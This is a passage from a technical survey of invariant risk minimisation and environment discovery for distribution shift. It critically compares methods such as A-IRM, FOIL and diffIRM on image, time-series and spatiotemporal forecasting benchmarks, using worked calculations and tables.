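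XRM assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than invariant ones. The XRM paper tests this assumption by making colour the invariant feature and digit shape the spurious one. When colour agreed with the label in 85% of cases, XRM's accuracy was 57%, compared with 85% for ERM. When colour agreed in 75% of cases, XRM's accuracy was 40%, compared with 75% for ERM.

### Creating environments by transforming the data

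Adaptive IRM (A-IRM) changes the examples themselves instead of sorting them. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, start with a family of transformations T_γ, such as rotations by an angle γ. Each value of γ defines an environment, and the method learns a distribution Π over these values together with the model. It minimises

E_γ[R^γ] + η·E_γ[‖∇_w R^γ‖²] + β·KL(Π‖Π₀)

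where R^γ is the loss on transformed data and the last term measures how far Π has moved from an initial distribution Π₀.

On Colored MNIST, γ is the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label. Standard IRM, trained on γ values of 0.1 and 0.2, reached 66.8% accuracy when tested at 0.9. A-IRM learned an average γ of about 0.35 and reached 72.3%, about the same as the 72.2% for IRM with hand-picked values of 0.2 and 0.8. On Rotated MNIST, where models classify digits at five angles, worst-case accuracy was 94.2% for A-IRM and 65.8% for IRM trained on 0° and 90°. A-IRM learned to use all the rotations about equally.

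Matymov and colleagues present this as automatic discovery of informative environments, but the comparison favours A-IRM because it could train on angles that IRM never encountered, including those in the test. A user who can recolour images at will already knows that colour is suspect, and could make it uninformative by setting γ to 0.5. The user must specify the transformations in advance, as Matymov and colleagues acknowledge, so the method only has to find how much to vary a property that the user has already picked.

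The method minimises the formula over both Π and the model, so it favours environments with a low loss and a low penalty. Only the last term keeps it from drifting towards easy environments. When Matymov and colleagues removed that term on Colored MNIST, the average γ fell to 0.20 and accuracy fell to 67.5%, so much of the benefit may come from the initial distribution.

### What the impossibility result rules out

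Testing on both of Lin and colleagues' processes resolves the apparent conflict between the impossibility result and the good scores of EIIL and XRM, which use no auxiliary variable. Colored MNIST follows the first process. Its variant MCOLOR, in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious, follows the second. The XRM figures come from separate experiments by Pezeshki and colleagues.

| Method | Colored MNIST (shape is invariant) | MCOLOR (colour is invariant) |
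|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| XRM with GroupDRO | 71% | 57% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL gains over 50 points on one task and loses over 60 on the other because it makes the same choice in both. The theorem rules out a method that finds the invariant features in every pooled dataset, but a method could still succeed whenever its assumption is true. An assumption such as "the easy feature is the spurious one" may be true of many image datasets. Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how often this assumption holds, though, because researchers built Waterbirds and Colored MNIST so that an easy feature would mislead.

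The theorem also does not show that the competing explanations of a dataset are equally plausible. In the example with two binary features, both processes are equally simple and nothing in the data favours either. With photographs, people know that the animal, not the meadow, determines the label "cow". That knowledge comes from outside the dataset and can justify treating the background as spurious, even though the pooled data cannot.

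An auxiliary variable does not remove the need for such knowledge. Pezeshki and colleagues note that checking whether the label is independent of the environment given the invariant features requires knowing those features first. But a doctor or an engineer can often judge whether the date or place of a measurement affects the label directly. EIIL and XRM require the network to learn the spurious feature before the invariant one, which is much harder to predict. ZIN's assumption is therefore easier to defend when a suitable auxiliary variable exists. Without one, a small validation set with the kind of shift expected in use can at least show whether the inferred environments help or, as on MCOLOR, make the model worse than ERM.

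## Why is it hard to define environments in data spread over space and time?

Time and place are the easiest auxiliary variables to obtain because most sensors record both. But researchers can't tell from these alone where one environment ends and the next begins.

In a typical case, Mo, Xiang and Di (2025) forecast weekly visits in 172 ZIP-code areas of New York between August 2020 and April 2022 in *diffIRM*, using past visits, COVID-19 cases, precipitation, points of interest, income and population. They also use five-minute readings from 307 traffic detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Records like these, which follow linked places over time, form a spatiotemporal graph.

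In the visits data, each sample contains three weeks of records for all 172 areas, and its label is the number of visits in each area over the next three weeks. The 56 training weeks contain only 51 such samples, and samples one week apart share two of their three input weeks. Counting each area separately gives 8,772 samples, but these are far from independent.

It is less clear what counts as an environment. Mo and colleagues define it as the hidden factor that governs how features and label arise. An environment would contain all the samples from one phase of the epidemic, for example, or from one season or group of districts, but no column in the dataset identifies this factor. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the examples within an environment are independent draws from a single distribution, which is rarely true of records like these.

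### Gradual change has no natural boundary

In *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022) point out that methods such as IRM require predefined boundaries between environments, but many applications have no visible boundaries. They give the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults from income, profession and marital status. The relation between these features and default changes slowly as society changes, so no particular date separates the old relation from the new one.

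Whether a spurious feature looks stable can depend on the dates used to divide the data. Suppose a feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases on 1 January and 70% on 1 July, and the agreement rate follows a smooth yearly wave. If a researcher splits the year at the end of June, the average agreement is 80% in both halves, so the feature looks invariant. Splitting it into October to March and April to September gives averages of about 86% and 74%, which shows that the agreement varies. Monthly slices show nearly the whole range, from 89.5% to 70.5%, but each contains a sixth as much data as a half-year.

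Data also keep changing within each period. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *FreKoo++* that dividing a stream into periods does not guarantee that the data within each period are independent and identically distributed. A model may then fit local disturbances that will not recur.

Some researchers therefore try to predict the change instead of looking for what stays the same. DRAIN, a method by Bai and colleagues, uses a recurrent network to generate the forecasting model's weights for each period in turn, and then for the next, unseen period. *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (2024) offers a proof that modelling drift in continuous time approximates it at least as well as modelling it in steps. These methods use the order of the periods, which IRM ignores, since swapping two environments leaves its objective unchanged. But they need the change to follow some pattern. Yu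 and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming smooth, incremental drift, because this assumption makes it hard to anticipate when a seasonal pattern will return.

### Cells of place and time

If conditions differ by both place and time, making every combination an environment leaves few observations in each. With 50 regions and 12 months, a year of daily records is split into 600 cells of about 30 observations, compared with 365 per region. By the calculation given earlier for finer segments, sampling noise then inflates the IRMv1 penalty 12 times as much in each cell as in a whole region, and 144 times as much in total. The visits data are even sparser, since dividing the 56 training weeks into four-week periods for each area produces 2,408 cells with four records each.

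Using the 50 regions and the 12 months as 62 overlapping environments would keep more data in each, but it can hide a spurious feature. Suppose a feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in the north in winter and the south in summer, but only 60% of the time in the north in summer and the south in winter. If these four combinations have equal amounts of data, the agreement is 75% in each part of the country and in each season, so the instability is visible only when the data is split by both.

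*Towards Invariant Time Series Forecasting in Smart Cities* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) divides its data by location alone. The paper explains this choice with an example in which traffic causes air pollution, which in turn causes respiratory illness. The link between pollution and illness may be weaker in a city with more green space, so comparing cities can show that illness is an unreliable predictor of pollution. But each location's data may include both winter and summer, and comparing locations would not reveal a relation that changes with the season in the same way everywhere.

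A forecasting system may also face a new place and a new period together. *VaryST* (2026) adds a third kind of change, in which observations that were available during training are missing when the system is used. In *Decoupled Invariant Attention Network for Multivariate Time-series Forecasting*, Xu, Fan and colleagues argue that space and time each have their own stable and unstable patterns, and that the boundaries between these patterns are ambiguous and shift. They add that handling space and time together makes the patterns harder to separate.

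### Neighbouring places share their conditions

In photographs of camels, the animal is in the foreground and the spurious scenery is in the background. Mo and colleagues contrast these photographs with spatiotemporal graphs, where the conditions at one place include what happens at the places linked to it. They call the resulting difficulty of telling invariant features from spurious ones "environment entanglement", and argue that it can make environment labels expensive or impossible to obtain. They define entanglement only qualitatively, but a small calculation shows how it can mislead IRM.

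Suppose that next week's visits in area B are 0.5 times this week's visits in B, plus 0.4 times this week's visits in the neighbouring area A, plus noise. All figures are deviations from the mean, and the visits in A and B have equal variance. If r is the correlation between A and B, the best slope for predicting B from its own past alone is

0.5 + 0.4·r

Closing a bridge between the areas might reduce r from 0.8 to 0.2. The slope would then fall from 0.82 to 0.58, although the equation for visits in B would not change. With the periods before and after the closure as environments, IRM would exclude B's own past as an unstable predictor. Adding A's visits to the input restores invariance, but in a real network A has neighbours of its own, so the researcher has to decide how far to extend the input.

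Each layer of a graph neural network, the usual model for such data, combines a place's features with those of its direct neighbours, so after three layers the representation of one place depends on places up to three links away. This can supply a cause missing from the place's own features, but it also brings in spurious features from places that belong to other environments.

### Many records, little independent information

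The noise calculations so far assume independent observations. Traffic readings five minutes apart are usually similar, and the derivatives that make up the IRMv1 penalty are then likely to be similar too. Suppose that these derivatives follow a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value is a fraction ρ of the previous one plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ. For a long series of n observations, each with variance v, the variance of the average is approximately

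(v/n)·(1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + …) = (v/n)·(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The series therefore gives as much information about the average as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent observations. For ρ = 0.9 and n = 5,000, that is about 263 independent observations. At one reading every five minutes, 5,000 readings cover about 17 days.

Correlation between places has a similar effect. If each pair of 307 detectors has a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the same storms slow every road, the average of all 307 is about as informative as the average of five independent detectors.

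At ρ = 0.9, sampling noise inflates the squared derivative 19 times as much as it would with independent data. In the two-input example with 5,000 observations per environment, e² = 1 and λ = 1,000, the noise would add about 15 to the objective for the correct predictor, instead of 0.8. The predictor that always outputs zero has an objective of 2, so the penalty would make it score better than the correct predictor.

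The two-batch estimate described earlier removes this bias for independent data but hardly helps here. Randomly splitting a series into two halves puts neighbouring readings in different halves, so the two halves' errors are not independent. At ρ = 0.9, the expected product of the two averages still contains 18/19 of the bias. Using the first and second halves of the period instead would remove almost all of it, but only if the distribution stayed the same throughout, which it doesn't when it changes gradually.

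Learning theory can handle some dependence between observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have proved error bounds for time series under mixing conditions, which require the dependence between observations to fade as the time between them grows. The bounds depend on how fast it fades and on how much the training and test distributions differ.

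### Causes that the data do not record

A forecast uses the past to predict the future, but outside events also affect the future. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning*, list epidemics, sudden temperature changes and new policies as examples. An unrecorded event of this kind acts like a hidden segment in the earlier mixture formula. If it is more common in some environments than others, the relation between past and future can differ between them even though the event's own effect stays the same.

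Suppose that next week's visits equal this week's on average, except when an epidemic wave begins and they fall by 30%. If waves begin in 5% of summer weeks and 30% of winter weeks, the best forecast is 0.985 times this week's visits in summer and 0.91 times in winter. People respond to a wave the same way in both seasons, but no single multiple is best in both, so IRM with an unlimited penalty would discard this week's visits.

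Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues also object that the input does not sufficiently determine the label, because some drivers are unrecorded. This is a less serious problem for IRM. If waves were equally likely in every environment, they would act as ordinary noise, which limits accuracy but does not change the average relation between input and label.

Recording the driver helps only if its value is known when the forecast is made. The visits data include COVID-19 cases, but a forecast made today can use only the cases reported so far, not those from a wave that begins next week.

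Inferring environments from the series is difficult too. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues consider the previous section's methods poorly suited to forecasting, partly because those methods don't use the order of the data, even though samples close together in time usually share an environment.

### A test period unlike any training period

The visits data also contain a change that happens after the training period, so no way of dividing that period into environments can expose the model to it. Mo and colleagues train on the first 56 weeks, use the next 16 to choose settings, and test on the final 16, which begin around the end of December 2021. The patterns in visits and case rates changed at about that time, which Mo and colleagues tentatively attribute to the Omicron variant.

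The training weeks also include only one winter. If visits behaved differently that winter, we cannot tell from the data whether the season or the phase of the epidemic was responsible. Data from a second winter without an epidemic would help to distinguish them, but splitting the first winter into shorter periods would not.

IRM can handle a new regime if the only changes are in the inputs or the spurious relations. If Omicron changed how people respond to a given number of reported cases, it changed the relation that the model has to learn, and invariance across earlier periods does not help. The theory that Wu and colleagues survey has the same limit, since the error bound has to account explicitly for an abrupt structural change. The test period may not be uniform either, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle differences within the test data.

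### The dispute over time slices

Despite these difficulties, many methods use periods of time as environments. Arjovsky and colleagues listed time as a possible environment in 2019, and Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues suggest seasons and policy periods. Time also satisfies one condition for a safe split, because the label cannot influence the date. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) gives the statistical justification. Conditions may change over time as long as the label depends on the same variables with the same coefficients. Under this assumption, the model should not rely on any relation that changes over time.

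Lopez-Paz, one of the inventors of IRM, rejects time slices as environments for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in use. He argues in a November 2026 paper that the model would discard genuinely new patterns because they are absent from earlier slices. He suggests using unrelated groups of users instead, but only briefly and without an experiment. He agrees with the philosopher Federica Russo that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

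An example with a permanent change shows how strong his objection is. Let Y = X₁ + c·X₂ + noise, where X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent and each have variance 1. The coefficient c is 0 until a new railway station opens and 1 afterwards. Suppose 10% of the training data in every region come from after the opening.

| Training | Weight on X₂ | Error after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, periods before and after as environments | 0 | 2 |
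| ERM, all data | 0.1 | 1.81 |
| IRM, regions as environments, all data | 0.1 | 1.81 |
| IRM, regions as environments, data after the opening only | 1 | 1 |

If the environments are time slices, IRM drops X₂ and never learns its new effect, no matter how much data arrives later, as long as the earlier period remains a training environment. If the environments are regions, IRM keeps X₂, but old data reduce its weight unless the researcher removes them. Regions also work only if the change reaches them all at the same time. If 10% of the data in one region and 40% in another came from after the change, the best weights on X₂ would be 0.1 and 0.4, and IRM would discard it. The same could happen with groups of users who take up a new habit at different times.

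A seasonal change is different because the season is known in advance, so the model can use it as an input. Suppose that c is 1 every winter and 0 every summer. With winter and summer as environments, IRM again drops X₂, which doubles the error in winter. With whole years as environments and the season as an input, the relation between the inputs and the label is the same in every environment, so IRM can keep X₂ for the winter. Dividing the data by time therefore does no harm if each slice covers a full cycle and the data span several years. Using the season as both an input and the environment would achieve nothing, because IRM compares environments only where their representations take the same values, and a winter sample would never match a summer one.

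Time slices are therefore suitable when the relation to be learned is constant, or varies only with something the model receives as an input. Lopez-Paz's objection applies when the relation changes permanently. But when a change has just begun, it is impossible to tell from the data whether it will last. In the railway example, a model that uses the new weight of 1 has an error of 1 if the change persists and 2 if it reverses, while a model that ignores X₂ has an error of 2 if the change persists and 1 if it reverses. Using the new weight is better on average only if the change is more likely to persist than to reverse.

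*Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) offers a compromise for linear models. It splits the coefficients at time t into two parts:

γₜ = β_inv + δₜ

The first part is the same at all times, and the second is the adjustment that explains the most additional variance at time t. In one of the paper's examples, the adjustment shrinks steadily from 3 to 1 but keeps the same direction, so only one number has to be estimated from recent data. In the railway example, the method would learn the weight on X₁ from the whole history and estimate the weight on X₂ from recent weeks. It would keep the new pattern without relearning the old one, although the first forecasts after the opening would still be wrong.

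## How has IRM been adapted to time series and spatiotemporal graphs?

The simplest adaptation leaves IRM almost unchanged and treats each place as an environment. Other adaptations use an algorithm to look for periods that behave differently, generate artificial environments from the recorded data, or do not use environments at all.

### Monitoring stations as environments

Zhang, Ren and colleagues apply IRMv1 to air-quality forecasts, treating each monitoring station as an environment. They change only the dummy multiplier. A forecast covers several pollutants at several future times, so they give each of these outputs its own multiplier, fixed at 1, and penalise the squared length of the gradient with respect to all of them. Separate multipliers prevent ozone forecasts that are too high from cancelling carbon monoxide forecasts that are too low, which could happen with a single multiplier.

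The data cover one year in Beijing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The models used seven days of records to forecast the next three days at one Beijing station. The table gives the mean squared error for two kinds of neural network, an LSTM (which reads the series step by step) and a transformer (which compares all steps with each other).

| Training stations | LSTM, ERM | LSTM, IRMv1 | Transformer, ERM | Transformer, IRMv1 |
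|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in Beijing | 0.655 | 0.652 | 0.238 | 0.228 |
| Two in Shenzhen | 0.986 | 0.942 | 0.860 | 0.785 |
| One in Shenzhen, one in Guangzhou | 0.959 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.654 |

IRMv1 reduced the transformer's error by 4% when trained on two stations in the test city, 9% with two stations in another city and 20% with stations in two other cities. This fits the earlier finding that IRM needs environments that differ. But local data helped far more than the penalty, since ERM trained in Beijing had an error of 0.238, compared with 0.654 for the best model trained elsewhere. The experiment also used only one test station, although the dataset has 36 in Beijing alone.

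A simulation by Zhang and colleagues extends the two-input example over time. With training environments at noise variances of 0.1 and 1 and a test environment at 2, ERM had an error of 3.61 and IRMv1 had an error of 2.33. Adding a third training environment at 0.01, further from the test value, raised these errors to 4.74 and 2.99. Adding one at 2 instead lowered them to 1.43 and 1.16. Similarity to the test data therefore mattered for both methods, and an extra environment could increase the error.

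### A loss that ignores level and scale

Many forecasting problems involve a single series, so there are no other locations to compare it with. Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues designed FOIL for this case. In their example, an influenza model should rely on temperature, whose effect on infections they assume is stable, rather than on the number of hospital records, because the share of records that concern influenza changes with the season.

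FOIL first tries to remove the effect of unrecorded events, such as a new epidemic or policy. Liu and colleagues assume that an unrecorded influence Z can only stretch and shift the outcome:

Y = α(Z)·Y_suf + β(Z)

Here Y_suf is the part of the outcome that the inputs determine. The numbers α(Z) and β(Z) may differ between samples but must stay constant within each forecast window.

If α(Z) is positive, rescaling the outcome to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within its window removes both numbers. FOIL rescales the forecast in the same way and compares the two. For a window of h steps, the surrogate loss is

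ℓ_suf = (1/h)·Σⱼ [ (ŷⱼ − mean(ŷ))/sd(ŷ) − (yⱼ − mean(y))/sd(y) ]²

This equals 2·(1 − r), where r is the correlation between forecast and outcome over the h steps. The loss therefore depends only on the shape of the forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts 100, 110 and 120 visits for the next three weeks, but an epidemic wave reduces the actual visits to 30% below the forecast, or 70, 77 and 84. The mean squared error is 1,095, but the surrogate loss is zero because both series rise in a straight line. Training on the surrogate loss therefore does not distort the model to explain the wave.

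The loss would also be zero for a forecast of 1, 2 and 3 visits, so FOIL adds the ordinary loss, with an adjustable weight, to make the model predict the right level. This brings back some of the influence of Z, a trade-off that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption also fails if an event begins within the window. If the wave starts in the second week, the outcome is 100, 77 and 84, and the surrogate loss rises to about 3.4 out of a possible 4. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing the window into several parts, but each part needs at least two steps for the rescaling to work.

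The surrogate loss protects only the training. A model given no information about a new wave will still fail to forecast the 30% drop.

### Finding periods in the series

FOIL next divides the samples into environments. It starts with random assignments, trains the representation φ and a shared predictor, and then alternates between these steps:

1. Hold φ fixed and fit a separate predictor for each environment, using the samples currently assigned to it.
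2. Move each sample to the environment whose predictor gives it the lowest surrogate loss.
3. Replace each sample's assignment by the most common one among the samples from r steps before it to r steps after it.
4. Train φ and the shared predictor again on the new environments.

The first two steps resemble the clustering in HRM but operate on the learned representation φ instead of the raw variables. If φ still contains spurious features, their relation to the outcome changes between environments, so fitting separate predictors can distinguish the environments. Dividing the data should not improve prediction once φ contains only invariant features.

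The third step uses the order of the data, which the earlier environment-inference methods ignore. With two environments, a run of samples surrounded by the other environment keeps its label after the vote only if it is longer than r, so a season can form its own environment but a single unusual week can't. The vote also limits how freely samples can be assigned to environments, and this freedom is what causes trouble for EIIL.

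For the invariance penalty, FOIL uses the variance of risks from V-REx instead of IRM's gradient. Training in step 4 minimises

average of R_suf over environments + λ₁·R + λ₂·variance of R_suf across environments

where R_suf is the average surrogate loss in an environment and R is the ordinary loss over all the data. V-REx has trouble when label noise differs between environments, and rescaling doesn't remove that trouble. Random week-to-week noise lowers the correlation between forecast and outcome, so a noisy period has a higher R_suf even under the correct model.

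FOIL can also treat concept shift as a spurious relation. If temperature really affects infections more in winter than in summer, separate predictors for the two seasons will fit better than a shared one, and the penalty will reduce the model's reliance on temperature.

Liu and colleagues used FOIL to infer two environments from United States influenza data, then examined them. One contained mostly winter weeks and the other mostly summer weeks, and weeks from the 2009–2010 swine flu period fell more often into the winter environment. This division makes epidemiological sense, but it doesn't show that the features FOIL discarded were spurious.

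### How much of FOIL's gain comes from invariance?

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues added FOIL to three existing forecasting networks and tested them on daily exchange rates, weekly influenza figures, and hourly temperatures of electrical transformers in two Chinese counties (ETTh1 and ETTh2). The table shows the average reduction in mean squared error over six forecast lengths.

| Network | Exchange rates | Influenza | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
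|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 81% | 76% | 85% | 78% |
| Crossformer | 62% | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| PatchTST | 31% | 27% | 10% | 11% |

FOIL reduced the error at every forecast length in all twelve combinations. However, the tested version includes RevIN, an existing method that rescales each input window and reverses the rescaling on the forecast. PatchTST already uses RevIN, so its smaller gains better indicate how much the rest of FOIL adds.

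A comparison on Informer separates these contributions. Because the datasets have no environment labels, Liu and colleagues divided the data into two to ten time segments of equal length and used them as the environments for IRM and V-REx. The figures are mean squared errors.

| Method | Exchange rates | Influenza | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| V-REx | 0.781 | 3.671 | 0.874 | 3.238 |
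| IRM | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 3.251 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| IRM with RevIN | 0.160 | 1.328 | 0.105 | 0.234 |
| EIIL with RevIN | 0.170 | 1.205 | 0.097 | 0.343 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

RevIN alone achieves 90–99% of FOIL's reduction in error relative to ERM. Adding IRM to RevIN lowers the error by only another 1–5%. FOIL outperforms the best competing method on each dataset by about 9–13%.

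Some of the figures are inconsistent with the paper's main results. The influenza column is supposed to show 16-week forecasts, but its error for ERM, 3.974, is the 12-week error in the main results, where the 16-week error is 4.187. On ETTh2, FOIL's error is 0.222 in the main results instead of 0.210, which would halve its lead over IRM with RevIN.

In an ablation, Liu and colleagues removed one part of FOIL at a time. The results also suggest that invariance was not the main source of the gain. Removing the surrogate loss worsened the forecasts most. Using a single environment, which makes the variance penalty zero, worsened them less, and still gave better forecasts than inferring environments without the vote among neighbouring times. The inferred environments therefore helped only when FOIL kept adjacent samples together.

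### Generating environments with diffIRM

Mo and colleagues argue that environments in spatiotemporal graphs are too entangled to label or infer, so they generate environments instead. Their method, diffIRM, published in *Transportation Science*, tries to vary everything except the causes of the label.

In diffIRM, a neural network first produces a mask, with a number m between 0 and 1 for each entry of the input, such as the case rate in one district in one week. A value near 1 marks the entry as causal. A diffusion model then generates an altered version of the input. Diffusion models add Gaussian noise to data in many small steps and use a neural network to remove it. In diffIRM, this denoising network is a graph network, so the altered value at one place can depend on its neighbours.

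The method combines the two versions entry by entry:

new input = m·(original value) + (1 − m)·(generated value)

If the original value is 10, the generated value is 4 and m is 0.8, the new value is 8.8. The label stays the same. Repeating this K times gives K altered copies of the training data, which serve as the environments.

The three networks train against each other. The forecasting model f and the mask try to lower the average loss L_aug on the altered data, while the diffusion model tries to raise it. The forecasting model also has to keep the following penalty small:

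r(f) = (1/K)·Σₖ [ Lₖ(f) − Lₖ(fₖ) ]

Lₖ is the loss in generated environment k, and fₖ is a predictor trained on that environment alone. If f has a loss of 5 in an environment where fₖ has a loss of 4, that environment adds 1 to the sum. ZIN makes the same comparison between a shared predictor and separate ones. In practice, Mo and colleagues avoid training K extra predictors by approximating the penalty using the gradient of the loss with respect to all of f's parameters.

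### The two-input example again

Mo and colleagues tested diffIRM on the two-input example, with training environments at e² = 4 and 7 and test environments at 8 and 9. None of the methods learned which environment an example came from. The errors in the last two columns are averages over the two test environments, calculated from the formulas given earlier.

| Method | Learned predictor | Test error | Test error if the noise variance in X₂ rises to 100 |
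|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.11·X₁ + 0.89·X₂ | 0.9 | 79 |
| Random changes to the inputs | 0.34·X₁ + 0.53·X₂ | 2.3 | 30 |
| diffIRM | 0.93·X₁ + 0.10·X₂ | 6.9 | 7.9 |

In this example, diffIRM recovers the cause, and its predictor is close to the invariant solution, X₁. But its error in the test environments is more than seven times that of ERM, because X₂ remains a reliable predictor there. diffIRM predicts better than ERM only when the noise variance in X₂ exceeds about 8.7.

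It is also unclear why diffIRM recovered the cause, because the mask is trained only to lower the loss on the altered data. The lowest possible training error is 5.5 if the mask protects the cause, X₁, and the diffusion model ruins X₂, but about 0.92 if the mask protects the spurious feature, X₂, instead, so the published objective favours protecting X₂. Protecting both would lower the error further, to 0.85. To stop the mask from marking everything as causal, Mo and colleagues add a term that pushes its average value towards 0.5.

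They check that X₂ adds no information about Y in the altered data once X₁ is known, so the trained mask evidently protected X₁ in this case. But diffIRM receives only pooled inputs and labels, so the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues applies to it, and its success here may come from a detail of the training.

### Forecasts of visits and traffic

The real-data experiments used the New York visits described earlier (SafeGraph) and two sets of Californian traffic readings. The table gives mean absolute errors, averaged over all forecast steps, for the visits and for PeMS08, which comes from 170 detectors around San Bernardino and Riverside. All the methods in the table forecast with the same graph network.

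| Method | SafeGraph | PeMS08 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 828.0 | 18.4 |
| IRMv1 | 468.7 | 18.1 |
| V-REx | 434.2 | 18.1 |
| diffIRM without the penalty | 221.1 | 17.4 |
| diffIRM without the mask | 122.4 | 16.7 |
| diffIRM | 102.5 | 16.1 |

On SafeGraph, diffIRM's error was 88% lower than ERM's and 78% lower than IRMv1's. On PeMS08, the reductions were 13% and 11%. Mo and colleagues attribute the larger reductions on SafeGraph to the pandemic, which changed visits far more than traffic changed in PeMS08.

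The comparison with IRMv1 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which environments IRMv1 used. The V-REx baseline treated each segment of the historical data as an environment. For the reasons given in the previous section, dividing the data differently might have changed either baseline's result considerably.

The large gain on SafeGraph is also based on little data. The dataset is one series of 90 weeks, and its single test period contains only 11 complete samples, which overlap heavily. The published table has no standard deviations. The two traffic datasets have many more readings, but each covers about two months, which leaves about 12 days for testing.

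With so few training samples, altering the inputs may help simply by making them harder for the network to memorise. Even without the invariance penalty, diffIRM achieved 84% of the full method's reduction in error relative to ERM. The real-data comparison doesn't include plain random noise, so it can't separate the effect of reduced memorisation from that of discovering causal features.

The results also depend strongly on the setup. When Mo and colleagues reduced the history from three weeks to one, diffIRM's error rose from 102.5 to 463.6, while ERM's rose from 828.0 to 934.5. Removing diffIRM's mask lowered its one-week error to 436.3. When the forecasting model was an LSTM, diffIRM reduced the error by nearly 30%, far less than with the graph network.

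### What diffIRM's theorem assumes

The paper includes a theorem that training with the penalty makes the forecasting model use exactly the causal features. The theorem's main condition is that the mask already identifies those features when the mask and the diffusion model reach equilibrium. An appendix gives an informal reason to expect this, which is that causal features are the most useful for lowering the loss. But in the two-input example, the most useful feature is X₂, the spurious one.

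Mo and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary, since a mask that lets the diffusion model alter causal features leads the forecasting model to drop some of them. This fits poorly with the SafeGraph experiment, where removing the mask raised the error only from 102.5 to 122.4. Either the diffusion model altered the causal features only slightly, or the method's success there doesn't depend on the mechanism in the theorem.

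A second assumption concerns the generated environments. If the approximation error of the network is negligible, the theorem requires

λ > L*(Y)/(δ·C)

where L*(Y) is the lowest loss without any inputs. C is the least amount by which a further alteration of a feature raises the lowest achievable loss, and δ is the share of a spurious feature's penalty that remains when the model has other features as well.

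In the published training procedure, however, the diffusion model draws a new alteration for every example in every environment and receives no input identifying the environment. All K environments therefore have the same distribution. With unlimited data, a predictor that is optimal in one is optimal in all of them, so C is zero and no λ is large enough. With finite data, the penalty would respond only to chance differences between the copies. It still halved the error on SafeGraph, perhaps by preventing overfitting. Another formula in the paper seems to suggest that each environment applies one fixed alteration to all its examples, which would avoid the problem.

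Mo and colleagues compare the learned mask's values for January 2021 and January 2022 and find that COVID-19 cases look more causal in the later month. They take this as a sign that the epidemic had come to affect people's movements more. If the effect of a given number of cases changed, this is concept shift, and the method's assumption of a fixed relation is false.

Another possible explanation is that, in both years, people ignored low case rates and stayed at home when rates were high. This would be one fixed, nonlinear relation, and a mask that depends on the input could legitimately mark cases as more important when they are high. January 2022 also falls in the test period, so the mask was presumably never trained on case rates like those of the Omicron wave. Its values for that month are an extrapolation and can't show which explanation is right.

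### Other meanings of invariance

CaST, a forecasting method by Xia and colleagues (2023), starts from an explicit causal model. Mo and colleagues place it in a group of methods that block spurious correlations through causal adjustment. One such technique, back-door adjustment, applies when the environment E influences both the input and the label. It replaces the ordinary prediction with

Σₑ P(Y | X, E = e)·P(E = e)

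The adjustment weights each environment by its overall frequency instead of its frequency among cases with the same X. If high traffic occurs mostly in winter, for example, the adjusted prediction for high traffic still weights summer by its share of all the data. This removes the misleading association between traffic and season, but it requires a correct causal diagram, which Mo and colleagues note can be hard to find for real applications.

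EERM (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is closer to IRM. It generates environments by altering graph data and penalises the variance of the losses across them, as V-REx does, but for classification rather than forecasting. Like diffIRM, it can expose a spurious feature only if the alterations change that feature's relation to the label, the limit on environment augmentation described earlier.

Xu and colleagues use the word "invariant" in a different sense in their attention network, DIAN. The network compares each series, and then each time step, with a summary of the whole input window. A softmax function turns the scores into "invariant" weights, and applying it to the negated scores gives the "variant" weights. If two series score 2 and 0, their invariant weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and their variant weights are 0.12 and 0.88.

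DIAN uses both invariant and variant patterns in its forecasts. To make the model less dependent on the variant patterns, Xu and colleagues swap them between time steps during training and require the model to predict the same outcome from the altered sample. Across five datasets, DIAN's mean absolute error was on average 11.3% lower than that of the best baseline. None of the baselines was an invariance method, so the experiments don't show how DIAN compares with IRM.

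The model also has no environments, so it can't compare how a pattern relates to the label across them. It treats the steadier patterns as invariant. But a steady pattern can be spurious, and a cause such as the COVID-19 case rate can vary widely while its effect on the label stays the same.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for classifying graphs without IRM or environment labels. The method assumes that the part of a graph that determines its label varies less between environments than the rest does. For example, if the task is to predict a molecule's property from its structure, a few chemical groups may determine the property while the rest of the molecule varies.

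To find that part without environment labels, Qiu and colleagues use the length of the vector that represents a graph inside the network. When they rewired a growing share of the edges in test graphs, the vector became shorter and accuracy fell. They attribute this to the trained network's weights, which respond strongly in only a few directions that suit familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. Their method, IDG, therefore looks for a subgraph that has a long vector and predicts the label. They report better results than existing methods on two graph benchmarks.

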